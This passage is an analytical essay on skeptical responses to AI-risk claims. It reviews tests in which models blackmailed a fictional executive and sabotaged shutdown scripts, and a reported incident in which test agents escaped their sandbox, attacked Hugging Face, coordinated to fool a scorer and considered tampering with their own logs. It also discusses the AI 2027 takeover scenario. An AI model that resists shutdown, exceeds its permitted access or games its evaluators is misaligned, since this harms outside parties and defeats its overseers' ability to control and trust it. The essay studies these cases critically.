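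The narrator of the YouTube video "No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown" says that no one told the model to blackmail anyone and that the researchers "didn't even hint at it", according to the transcript in Playing in the World Game's *AI’s go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025). The video's source list, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, cites a May news story for the blackmail and the appendix to the June study for the absence of hints. The narrator therefore simplifies the story by combining the blackmail from one test with the neutral instructions from another, and the claim about hints is doubtful for the May test. The video's title is also wrong, because the target was a fictional character, not a researcher.

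The narrator also says that a model "literally tried to murder a company employee". In an extreme version of the June test, the fictional executive was trapped in a server room, and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would save him. The programmer Simon Willison reports that only three of the models he lists cancelled the alert less than half the time: Claude Sonnet 4 (22 percent), GPT-4.5 (7 percent) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (never). Brown is right to object to "murder", since there was no employee. His objection to "blackmail" is weaker, because a message that threatens to expose an affair unless the reader gives in is a blackmail message even if its reader is fictional.

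It is much less clear whether a stable goal produced the messages. The channel AI Explained, which advertises itself as free of hype, asks in its description of *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?*, "But do these models *want* this?" Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was a test. One would expect the opposite pattern if the model had merely been playing along with an obvious test. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, and whatever made the model suspicious in some runs may also have made it cautious.

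A later result is some evidence against a deep drive to survive. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this evaluation (The Next Web, 2026). The company achieved this with a new set of training data. A habit that developers can remove with one data set was probably not a fixed feature of such systems. But a model can also score zero by recognizing a famous test, so the result is better evidence of how the newer models behave on this test than of how they behave elsewhere.

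Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no such case in a real deployment, and Fortune quotes the caveat that real deployments "typically offer much more nuanced alternatives" than failure or harm. The researchers and Brown agree on this point, but the video's narrator goes further than the evidence supports.

### The shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave several models a few math problems. It told them that asking for another problem would lead to a shutdown, and to allow the shutdown. According to BetaNews' *OpenAI ChatGPT o3 caught sabotaging shutdown in terrifying AI test*, OpenAI's o3 sometimes rewrote the shutdown script or redefined the command so it no longer worked. Palisade counted sabotage in 7 of o3's 100 runs, and in 79 of 100 when it left out the instruction to allow the shutdown.

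Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* reports that the models only "sometimes" refused. The Independent's *AI revolt* states without qualification in its headline that the model "refuses to shut down when instructed", and the article attributes the sabotage to "self-preservation". With the instruction in place, o3 complied in 93 of 100 runs, so "revolt" overstates the result.

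A more mundane explanation than a goal of self-preservation is that the model had been told to finish the problems and the shutdown script would have stopped it from doing so. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, tested this in July 2025 by telling models explicitly that the shutdown took priority over the remaining problems. The models then complied. This suggests o3 was resolving an ambiguity about which instruction came first, though it did so badly in the seven runs where it had been told to allow the shutdown.

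Soares's argument about instrumental convergence doesn't require a model to want to live, a point some skeptics miss. A model that disables a shutdown script so it can finish its arithmetic is a small example of what he describes. But the test doesn't show that the model would plan ahead to protect itself or hide what it had done.

A comment under *OpenAI’s o1 tried to avoid being shut down, and lied about it*, a forum post about an earlier OpenAI model, states the skeptical case well. The commenter says that a model told to play an entity that must put one goal above all later instructions will occasionally find the one route to the goal that testers deliberately left open. This fits tests that order a model to pursue a goal no matter what. It fits Palisade's test less well, because that test explicitly instructed the model to do the opposite.

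### A chatbot's forecast of extinction

Misleading safety videos also draw criticism from people who take extinction risk seriously. One popular video displayed the words "70% chance of extinction" and attributed the figure to two chatbots, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. LessWrong comments on the video were all positive until one commenter objected, "for the sake of evenness", that the forum would rightly criticize an equally misleading video with the opposite conclusion.

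The commenter mainly objected to how the makers got their quotations. They seemed to have chosen prompts that would produce frightening answers, including one that asked a chatbot to restate its reply in a more "entertaining, blunt, short" form. The narrator suggested that the work of Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever had probably been part of the AI's "risk calculations". But a language model asked for a probability doesn't normally carry out a risk assessment, and many of the conversations it learned from contain alarming numbers.

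The video itself contained a reason to distrust the figure. A newer version of the chatbot gave a 40 to 50 percent chance of extinction. When the video's makers asked it to be completely honest, blunt and realistic, it gave humanity a 30 to 40 percent chance of survival, which implies a 60 to 70 percent chance of extinction. The chatbots did produce these numbers, but only when asked, and an estimate that changes this much with the wording of the request isn't a stable judgment.

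The commenter also found the video unfair to the research. The video cited an Anthropic study as showing that AI deception can be undetectable, although later work had found that fairly simple probes of a model's internal activity could catch the deceptive models in that study. The commenter acknowledged that any video has to give up some accuracy to reach an audience, and that a more careful text of their own had not spread widely.

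### Whether contrived tests count

A contrived test can still reveal a weakness. When a bank sends its staff a fake phishing email, an employee who types in a password has revealed one. Defenders of the tests similarly argue that a test shows what a system can do under stated conditions. Before 2025, someone could have claimed that no leading model would threaten a person without being told to, but the blackmail tests showed that this was false.

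The reply doesn't establish how often to expect the behavior, which depends on both the rate under the test's conditions and how often those conditions arise. Suppose a model does something harmful in 96 percent of runs under certain conditions, and these arise in one of every ten million real tasks. The harmful act then occurs about once in ten million tasks. Even at that rate, a company whose agents perform 100 million tasks a day would see about ten cases daily. Both frequencies are invented, because nobody has measured how often a real assistant learns both that it will be replaced and that a manager is having an affair.

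Researchers also look for failures deliberately. If they try many scenarios and publish the one with the most striking result, the 96 percent rate applies to that scenario and doesn't reliably predict the rates in others. Similarly, the click rate in the bank's phishing test depends on how convincing the fake email was.

Another version of the objection is that the model treats the scenario as fiction and continues the story. The Next Web replies that it makes no difference to the executive receiving the email whether it came from genuine self-preservation or a perfect imitation. This is right about the harm, and a safe assistant shouldn't commit blackmail just because its surroundings resemble a thriller. But the distinction matters for predicting behavior, because if the models are responding to the cues of a thriller, an office without those cues is safer than the headline rate suggests,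 unless someone adds them on purpose.

So Brown's objection works against anyone who infers everyday danger directly from the blackmail rates. It doesn't explain away the results, and he doesn't quite claim that it does. For a while, skeptics could add that nothing similar had happened outside a simulation.

### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a set of OpenAI hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that each agent was instructed to exploit one specified weakness and no other. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be exploited that way.

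Agents given impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages, and some got onto the internet. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues to how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents had misunderstood the scorer and that their efforts did not improve their scores.

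Other disclosures followed. A ZDNET article reposted on SoylentNews mentions that Anthropic's models had also accidentally attacked outside organizations during safety testing. Anadolu Agency reported that the models attacked three organizations and that the evaluations had been misconfigured. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI described six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behavior in September.

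### Misconfiguration, negligence or marketing

In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, Newport denied that any agent had gone rogue, arguing that such systems are designed to get around internet restrictions and break into servers. He was writing a month before the investigators published. The instructions they describe make his argument hard to sustain as he stated it, because OpenAI had asked for a particular kind of break-in on a particular program and the agents went after another company. But he also reports that agents in these exercises often ignore the suggested weakness and find another, so OpenAI had reason to expect some disobedience.

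The programmer known as Prime made a video called "Scary Story or Marketing Stunt". According to a third-party summary, *OpenAI model accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, he rejects both descriptions in the video's title and blames negligence, because OpenAI apparently left the experiment unwatched over a weekend. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, also faults the company in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, saying that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident and that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

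The evidence for negligence is strong. ExploitGym comes with its own sealed environment, and the ZDNET article reports that OpenAI may have replaced it with something weaker. Newport cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned of a "breakaway hacking incident". According to the company's own timeline, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Negligence explains why nothing stopped the agents but not why they tried, which a careful company would also want to know.

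Some skeptics cite misconfiguration to deny that the agents behaved badly. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writes that the agents were not "cheating" or "hacking" but were improperly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server. This goes too far, because Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. At least 20 percent of the agents they studied also expressed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions to fool the scorer. "Cheating" is the ordinary word for this, whether or not the agents experienced anything.

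John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, defends the marketing reading, calling the affair "primarily a public-relations story" in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. He compares it with 2019, when OpenAI said its model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. He doesn't deny the break-in, and says language models are getting quite good at finding security holes. He is criticizing how OpenAI told the story, and he may be right about that. But the claim that the incident itself was a stunt fails, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16, before anyone knew that OpenAI was responsible. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, adds that OpenAI failed to notice for days that its models were attacking a partner, a failure that a company would be unlikely to advertise.

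Exaggerated claims from the other side were easier for skeptics to criticize. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a viral account in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorses a rebuttal by Anil Seth, who studies consciousness. Seth objects to the language but accepts that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things" and that testing needs to be much safer. Seth and Patel disagree less than it appeared on social media.

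Responsibility is now also a legal question, with a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general investigating. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that an inquiry into the models' behavior rather than managers' decisions could give the company a defense. That is a good reason to be careful with the word "rogue" in a subpoena, but it has no bearing on whether the agents broke their instructions.

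### What the break-in supports

There is better evidence that the behavior occurred here than in any of the earlier reports, because the victim was real and recorded the attack independently. It is also fairly clear that nobody asked for it. OpenAI has an interest in saying that the agents took actions "that no human directed", but the investigators' account of the instructions supports the claim. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, as Anthropic had for the bioweapons example on SciShow, but unlike the model in that example, these agents went against what the testers wanted. However, the agents also took requests from one another, and OpenAI had trained some models to cooperate.

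The evidence for a stable goal is mixed. The agents pursued a passing score for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. This was more persistence than anything in the 2025 tests. But as far as their reasoning shows, their goal was to satisfy a scorer. "Was this really running amok? No," the computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American. The investigators did not examine whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. They had six days on site and relied on data that OpenAI supplied. They also left much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and say they can't rule out that it misled them.

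About 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity filters off. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence about whether a chatbot in ordinary use would steal from someone else's server. But the extinction argument is about powerful systems wherever they run, and a developer's own test servers are one place where such a system would first exist. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* concludes that "we are losing control of AI agents", which is too broad a conclusion to draw from a few incidents in tests, most of them at two companies.

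The incident weakens the complaint about contrived conditions. Anthropic's researchers had to build a situation in which a model could only fail or do harm. OpenAI created a similar one by accident when it gave agents tasks that had no permitted solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Customers also give agents impossible tasks, usually unknowingly, but they seldom also reduce safeguards and let the agents run unsupervised for several days.

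## Skeptical responses to AI 2027 and its videos

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about what future AI models might do, whereas the blackmail tests and the break-in at Hugging Face concern things that models have already done. Daniel Kokotajlo led the project, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The website also offers numerical forecasts to support the story, so critics have attacked *AI 2027* both as fiction and as science.

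### From better coders to extinction

In Filan's *50* (2026), episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland summarizes the plot. The main steps are these:

1. In 2025 and 2026, AI gets better at programming and starts to speed up AI research, most of all at a fictional American company called OpenBrain.
2. Early in 2027, AI can do nearly all of OpenBrain's coding. China steals the model, which shrinks OpenBrain's lead and makes slowing down look more dangerous.
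3. Each generation of AI helps to build the next. Within about a year, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence.
4. The AI acquires goals that its makers didn't intend. Staff see signs that it is sabotaging alignment research, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

In the "race" ending, which the authors consider more likely, the committee continues development. The AI designs successors that share its own goals, people give it more and more work because it is so capable, and robots build more robots. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer method of development, which works.

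Lifland doesn't expect events to follow the script in detail. He puts the chance of AI having the particular goals it has in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. The authors considered 2027 one of the most likely single years for AI to automate all human work, but their median dates were later. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a reply to critics that shares the scenario's title, explains the difference with three possible shocks: a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest. If each has a 30 percent chance, none belongs in the most likely story, but if they are also independent, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one will happen and delay everything.

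The main video version of AI 2027 comes from AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours. According to 80,000 Hours (2025), the video had 8.9 million views by December 2025 (its table says 2024, an evident error) and cost about $160,000, including staff time. The BBC World Service and the YouTuber Mithuna also made videos about the scenario, and both did far better than usual.

### A story in place of an argument

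In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus calls AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He supports the authors' aim of getting people to act, but thinks the scenario relies on narrative technique where it should forecast. For example, when the story needs a more capable AI, it may skip over how anyone built it and cut to the president's advisers, who have seen the new system in a briefing.

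He also calculates that if the story needs eight independent events, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance of all eight is about 4 in 100 billion. But he made up the 5 percent, and the events are not independent, since an AI that has automated coding is more likely to automate research. The result also covers only one route to disaster, as with Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story.

Marcus has a better case when he asks for a mechanism. The second of OpenBrain's five systems improves by training on synthetic data, or examples that AI generates. This works for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but nobody can check an AI's answer about what a 30 percent tariff would do to the world economy. The early steps of the story mostly require coding, so the objection is stronger against the later steps, in which AI outmaneuvers governments.

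He is less fair about the third system, whose "neuralese recurrence" he dismisses as science fiction mumbo jumbo. AI 2027 explains the term. A language model that reasons in several stages mostly has to write its intermediate results as words and read them back. With neuralese, it would feed its internal numbers directly back into itself. These would carry much more information than words, but people couldn't read them. This is a specific technical proposal, though describing it doesn't show that it will work by 2027.

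According to 80,000 Hours, many viewers of the AI in Context video objected to its framing of America against China, called it too speculative or alarmist, or said that language models are just "prediction tools" that can't reach superintelligence. These critics were a minority, since more than 97 percent of viewers who rated the video liked it. Matt Reardon made a more basic criticism, that the video doesn't make an argument.

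The makers partly chose this. They list the story form among the reasons for the video's success, because "people are compelled to keep watching", and Lifland says that a scenario feels more pressing than an abstract argument. A story can contain an argument if it explains why one event would lead to the next. The website's appendices are meant to explain this, but someone who only watches the video has to trust the storyteller. The average view also covered just 29 percent of the video, so fewer than a third of views can have played it in full.

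80,000 Hours gives part of the credit to "citing serious researchers". Viewers can't tell from such citations how typical those researchers are. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The scenario relies on new techniques as well as scale, so the survey doesn't directly contradict it, but viewers should know that the scenario's expectations are far from standard in the field.

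### Ideology, China and the missing exit

Bender and Hanna (2025) refuse to debate the AI 2027 scenario in *AGI*, an episode of their podcast recorded in April. Bender says their purpose is to ridicule it. They attribute it to "TESCREAL", an acronym for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. AI 2027's authors have ties to some of these movements, and shared beliefs can make a group too quick to accept a premise. But knowing about these ties does little to help a listener judge whether AI will automate its own research.

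Some of their specific objections are more useful. Hanna, who has studied protest, laughs at the prediction that 10,000 people will march against AI in Washington, a crowd she considers small for that city. She complains that AI 2027 treats people like background characters in a game, and a member of the live audience notes that the word "union" never appears in it. If organized workers or voters could slow AI down, a forecast that leaves them out will predict dates that are too early.

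The hosts also accuse AI 2027 of Sinophobia, because China appears mainly as a thief and a rival. Philip, the host of AI Explained, criticized the same part of the story without discussing prejudice. He pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave its models away, and he thought the West was almost as likely to steal from China. The theft matters to the plot because it leaves OpenBrain only a few months ahead when the committee votes. If China developed comparable AI without stealing it, the pressure to race would be much the same.

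Bender and Hanna are about half right about inevitability. The scenario has two endings and the outcome depends on a human decision, so it doesn't present extinction as certain. But superintelligence arrives in both endings, and the committee can choose only how carefully to build it. Lifland says he and his co-authors tried to write a good ending in which solving alignment takes longer than a few months, and couldn't find political assumptions that made it believable. They may have been right about politics in 2025, but a viewer could easily conclude that nobody can stop the technology.

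Later evidence has weakened one of the hosts' objections. In response to the enormous new data centers described in AI 2027, Hanna said that Microsoft and others were already scaling back construction. The forecasters later checked their predictions and found that computing power had grown mostly as they expected, except perhaps for the largest single training run.

### The sloth with an abacus

The forecasts behind AI 2027 use METR's time horizons at an 80 percent success rate. In one of the two forecasting methods, the horizon starts at 15 minutes in early 2025 and first doubles in 4.5 months. AI 2027 gave about 40 percent of the probability to a "superexponential" (faster than exponential) curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

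On this curve, the first n doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so the total time approaches 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value.

According to the AI Futures Project, Peter Johnson, a commenter on Reddit and LessWrong, objected that on this curve even a model that started at "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. One forecaster's threshold for a superhuman coder was about six weeks of work, or 250 hours. The curve reaches that threshold in about 29 months from a start of 15 minutes, and in about 45 months from 15 nanoseconds, a start 60 billion times shorter. When Johnson ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The median was 2035, because the simulation also gave weight to slower curves.

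The AI 2027 team conceded that their curve was "quick-and-dirty" and that they should have made clearer how strongly it affects the results. They defended using it from 2025 onward, arguing that a formula can describe a few years well even if it gives nonsense outside that range. They also said they had relied more on their other method, which estimates when AI will master a set of research tasks and then adds time for the gaps between those tasks and real work.

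A computational physicist who went through the code found problems there too. The published explanation showed a curve fitted to test scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgment. A widely shared graph of the "AI 2027" prediction didn't come from the model. The physicist also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes and promised corrections, but still said superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility.

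These criticisms show that the forecast was much less precise than its graphs suggested, but not that the date should be decades away. Going from 15 minutes to 250 hours takes ten doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they would take 45 months and end in early 2029 instead of late 2027. At METR's older rate of seven months, they would end in early 2031. A skeptic who expects a much longer wait has to argue that the trend will slow down or that the horizon measures the wrong thing.

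For the third step of its story, from automated coding to superintelligence, AI 2027 estimated that human researchers alone would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence, and that AI would compress this into roughly a year. Steve Newman objected that this requires a speedup of about 250 times in every part of the research. Under Amdahl's law, if part of the work can't go faster, the overall speedup is at most one divided by that part's share of the original time. A 250-fold speedup therefore requires that share to be no more than 0.4 percent.

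AI 2027 endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argues that once AI is better than the best people at every research task, human work no longer slows research, and the main remaining limit is computing power for experiments. He thinks an AI with much better judgment about which experiments to run might get more than 100 times as much from the same computers. This is a guess about abilities nobody has observed, extrapolated from the difference between average and excellent employees. Newman's objection is therefore still open, and it would matter even if AI did all the coding.

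### Philip and Lifland on benchmarks

Philip discussed AI 2027 in *AI CEO*, a video he made days after the scenario came out. He praised Kokotajlo's record and admired the authors for committing to dates, but the report didn't convince him. He ends by saying he disputes "just the timelines" and expects an epochal decade instead of an epochal couple of years.

He mainly complains that AI does better on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, than in messy real work. A superhuman coder inside a company would have to deal with whole teams, get permissions and use common sense. An AI that designs fighter jets can improve only as far as its simulation matches a real aircraft. A company short of computing power wouldn't let a model choose its experiments if the model were only 80 percent as good as its best researchers.

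Lifland replied in a comment under the video that the published forecast does try to estimate the gaps between benchmarks and the real world, and that it was "totally fair" to think they would take longer to cross. Philip responded that the forecast ignored two of his four main concerns and assumed that a third, an interruption to the supply of money or chips, would not happen.

Philip gave proprietary data as an example. He expected AI to beat people on every public benchmark by 2027 or 2028, but he argued that some knowledge belongs to specialist companies, or to a few top researchers who know what to optimize for. The owners would know its value and ration it, so later models would be incredible at 90 percent of the work and oddly weak at the rest. This is a strong objection to a rapid takeover of the whole economy, but a weaker one to the step that starts an intelligence explosion, because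 an AI company already owns its code and the records of its experiments.

Philip also objected that the forecast uses tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, a rate he called "shockingly unreliable" for anything fully autonomous and transformative. He added that benchmarks contain too many tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting code or solving school mathematics, and too few that require 99 percent reliability or better, such as a first strike in a cyberwar.

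This matters less when someone can check the result. If a test reveals each failure and the agent can make three independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at a single task rises from 80 to more than 99 percent. Much programming allows such retries, but a long secret plan doesn't. Philip's argument, like Brown's coding tests, therefore counts more against a takeover than against automated coders.

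The exchange also shows why two people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes the same observation about Lifland and the start-up Mechanize. Someone may expect human-level AI later because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly, or because they think high scores mean less. New benchmark records should change the mind of the first kind of skeptic but not the second.

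Philip predicted that even by 2030, models won't be able to hack into AI servers, copy themselves and evade detection with 95 or 99 percent reliability and no human help. He promised to admit he was wrong if they could by February 2027. OpenAI's agents did part of this in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, but one detected intrusion falls well short of his standard.

Philip also mocked the scenario's prediction that in 2027 only 4 percent of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem. The authors replied that the Gallup poll they had in mind rarely moves, and that climate change had recently scored 1 percent. By August 2026 they called public attention their biggest error, because the poll had shown no progress toward even 4 percent. The evidence so far goes against Philip, although he was talking about a world that already had AI that could copy itself and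 hack.

### How the predictions have fared

The authors have graded the scenario twice. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Some individual results from the two gradings:

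| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding benchmark, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Chinese models' lag behind the best American ones, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
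| China's government merges the country's AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |

AI 2027 also had OpenBrain finish 2025 with an AI that was "great at helping with AI research". Marcus had doubted this, and the AI 2027 team's own grading partly supports him, as it found that AI was helping a good deal with coding but less with the rest of research.

The overall percentages depend on the authors' own choices. When they averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the first grade rose from about 65 to 75 percent, or to 84 percent if they took the median. They preferred the lower figures because nearly half of the individual predictions concerned computing power. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside count, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and 22 as still emerging or not yet testable.

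AI 2027 describes its forecasts through 2026 as more grounded than the later ones because they mostly extend existing trends, so its success so far tests the easier part of the scenario. The feedback loop depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and progress on that measure is well behind the forecast. The AI Futures Project says this low grade may be unfairly harsh because AI 2027 overestimated the speedup in early 2025, so progress is now being measured from too high a starting point. But the overestimate also means that AI was speeding up research less at the start than the scenario assumed.

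Their forecasts got later during 2025, then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. They define an automated coder as AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using it. In August, they reported slightly earlier dates again. They calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75 percent of the scenario's pace.

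The August forecasts also state more clearly than before that they assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowdown. This makes the technical claim clearer, but it gives the public a less complete forecast, because someone planning for 2028 also needs to know how likely a slowdown is.

### What a missed date would refute

If people still write much of the leading companies' code at the end of 2027, the scenario's schedule will have been wrong. That would count only a little against authors who called 2027 the most likely single year but expected later dates overall, and heavily against anyone who told viewers to expect superintelligence that year. It would also be a reason to trust the forecasting method less, particularly if the delay came from a bottleneck that Philip or Newman had described and the authors had set aside.

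The later steps are conditional claims, so a delay in the first step doesn't test them. If AI automates coding in 2031, it will still be unclear whether research then speeds up 250-fold, whether the resulting AI has the wrong goals, and whether anyone can stop it. An automated coder that arrives on time would show that the forecasters were right about coding, but it wouldn't settle those questions either. The most informative result for the third step would be several years in which AI does all the coding and progress stays close to its old speed.

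AI 2027 has invited skeptics to bet against it, and one bet covers its first milestone, a superhuman AI coder. Diego Basch will receive $100 if AI hasn't reached that milestone by the end of 2028, and will pay $100 if it has. The authors say most of the offers they receive are about whether an intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 or 2028. They would prefer conditional bets about what would follow such an explosion, which could test the rest of the scenario.

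## The claim that AI doom is unfalsifiable, and the machine learning channels that debate it

A bet forces people to specify in advance what would prove them wrong, and skeptics complain that most people who predict extinction never do so. The complaint draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory has to rule something out. "All swans are white" qualifies, because a single black swan would refute it. Applied to AI, the reasoning runs as follows:

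1. A scientific claim specifies what would count against it.
2. Predictions of AI doom don't. If a chatbot threatens someone, believers feel confirmed. If it is kind, they say it may be pretending, and if nothing happens by the date they gave, they move the date.
3. So the predictions aren't science.
4. They are closer to religion, with an all-powerful being, an end of the world and a few people who know how to prevent it.

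Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called "AI doomism" nearly "indistinguishable from an apocalyptic religion", in a remark that Techdirt quotes. The article ends by arguing that doomers would never admit they were wrong, even if no catastrophe came.

Comparing AI doom to religion adds little to the complaint that it can't be tested. Many sound warnings are about destruction, and they should be judged by whether the people who give them check their own predictions. Unlike a doomsday cult, AI 2027 has twice graded its predictions in public and reported that events were moving more slowly than predicted. Other people in the movement have been much less specific.

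### Shapiro and extraordinary evidence

David Shapiro (no connection with Liron Shapira, who debates skeptics on his show Doom Debates) started his YouTube channel because he was worried about AI. He also wrote a book on giving AI values that would make it more benevolent over time. He has since left the AI safety movement, and he explains why in a Substack post written soon after AI 2027 came out, *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*. He says he pressed people in AI safety for data or models supporting their premises, and "they had nothing."

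A claim is extraordinary if it starts with a low probability, and evidence raises that probability only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Someone who starts at 0.1 percent needs evidence about 110 times more likely in a dangerous world than in a safe one to reach 10 percent, and about 1,000 times more likely to reach 50 percent. The demand for extraordinary evidence is therefore fair against the claim Shapiro quotes, that AI "will probably kill everyone", but someone who only thinks the risk is too high to ignore needs much weaker evidence. The starting probability is also disputed, because no earlier technology was more intelligent than its makers, so the safety record of earlier technologies may be a poor guide.

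Shapiro's own evidence is weak. He advises readers to ask Claude and ChatGPT whether they care about human life, and reports that they do. But developers train chatbots to give that answer, so we would expect them to give it whatever their goals were. He also says his experiments showed that he could easily give an AI any values he wanted. If that is true of advanced systems, it is encouraging for alignment, but it also means that anyone who wanted to give them cruel values could easily do so.

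He says AI 2027 assumes that alignment is "inherently difficult or impossible", though he concedes that AI 2027 never states this. It can't be assuming that alignment is impossible, since alignment succeeds in one of its two endings. His better point is that people who worried about AI for decades did not foresee that text prediction would take it this far. That should lower confidence in their detailed forecasts.

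### Haldar's account of the airstrikes

Vivek Haldar's video script "AI doomers will doom us" is mainly about the doomers' remedy. Haldar says Yudkowsky advocates "airstriking datacenters that could possibly be training an AGI", even at the risk of a nuclear exchange. The proposal comes from Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay in TIME. In the lines Techdirt quotes, he wants governments to be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and to treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange".

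Haldar is right about the strikes and the nuclear risk, but he leaves out that Yudkowsky was describing how states should enforce an international ban on large training runs, and that "rogue" means a data center that violates the ban. His later paraphrase, "it's better to provoke nuclear war than get to AGI", goes too far, since Yudkowsky asked governments to accept some risk of nuclear war, not to start one. Shapiro's error is worse. He puts "bomb the data centers, and to hell with any political fallout" in quotation marks and says that Yudkowsky told TIME this, but the essay contains no such sentence.

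Defenders of the proposal sometimes make it sound milder than it is. In a debate with John Alioto, Shapira says it isn't a call for violence, because the strikes would target a violator of a treaty that countries had adopted democratically. Alioto objects that this misstates Yudkowsky's position. He has a point, because in the essay Yudkowsky also contemplates striking a country that never joined the agreement, which is harder to describe as law enforcement.

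Haldar traces this willingness to longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the reachable universe could support 10⁵⁸ future minds, and Haldar worries that a billion deaths would seem unimportant by comparison. If 10⁵⁸ lives are at stake, cutting the risk by one part in 10⁴⁰ saves 10¹⁸ of them on average, over a hundred million times the number of people now alive. No experiment could detect so small a change in risk, so none could show that the sacrifice was pointless.

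But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on those numbers, because he thinks the risk is high. Even at 10 percent, the expected death toll among people alive today is about 800 million, without counting future minds. Haldar's objection works against someone who admits the probability is tiny but still demands enormous sacrifices.

One of his own examples is awkward for the unfalsifiability argument. He praises the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed to restrain their research on recombinant DNA because they feared that splicing genes might create a killer virus. They took precautions while the danger was still hypothetical and relaxed them as they learned more, which is roughly what the more moderate safety campaigners want from AI companies.

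### The Mechanize essay

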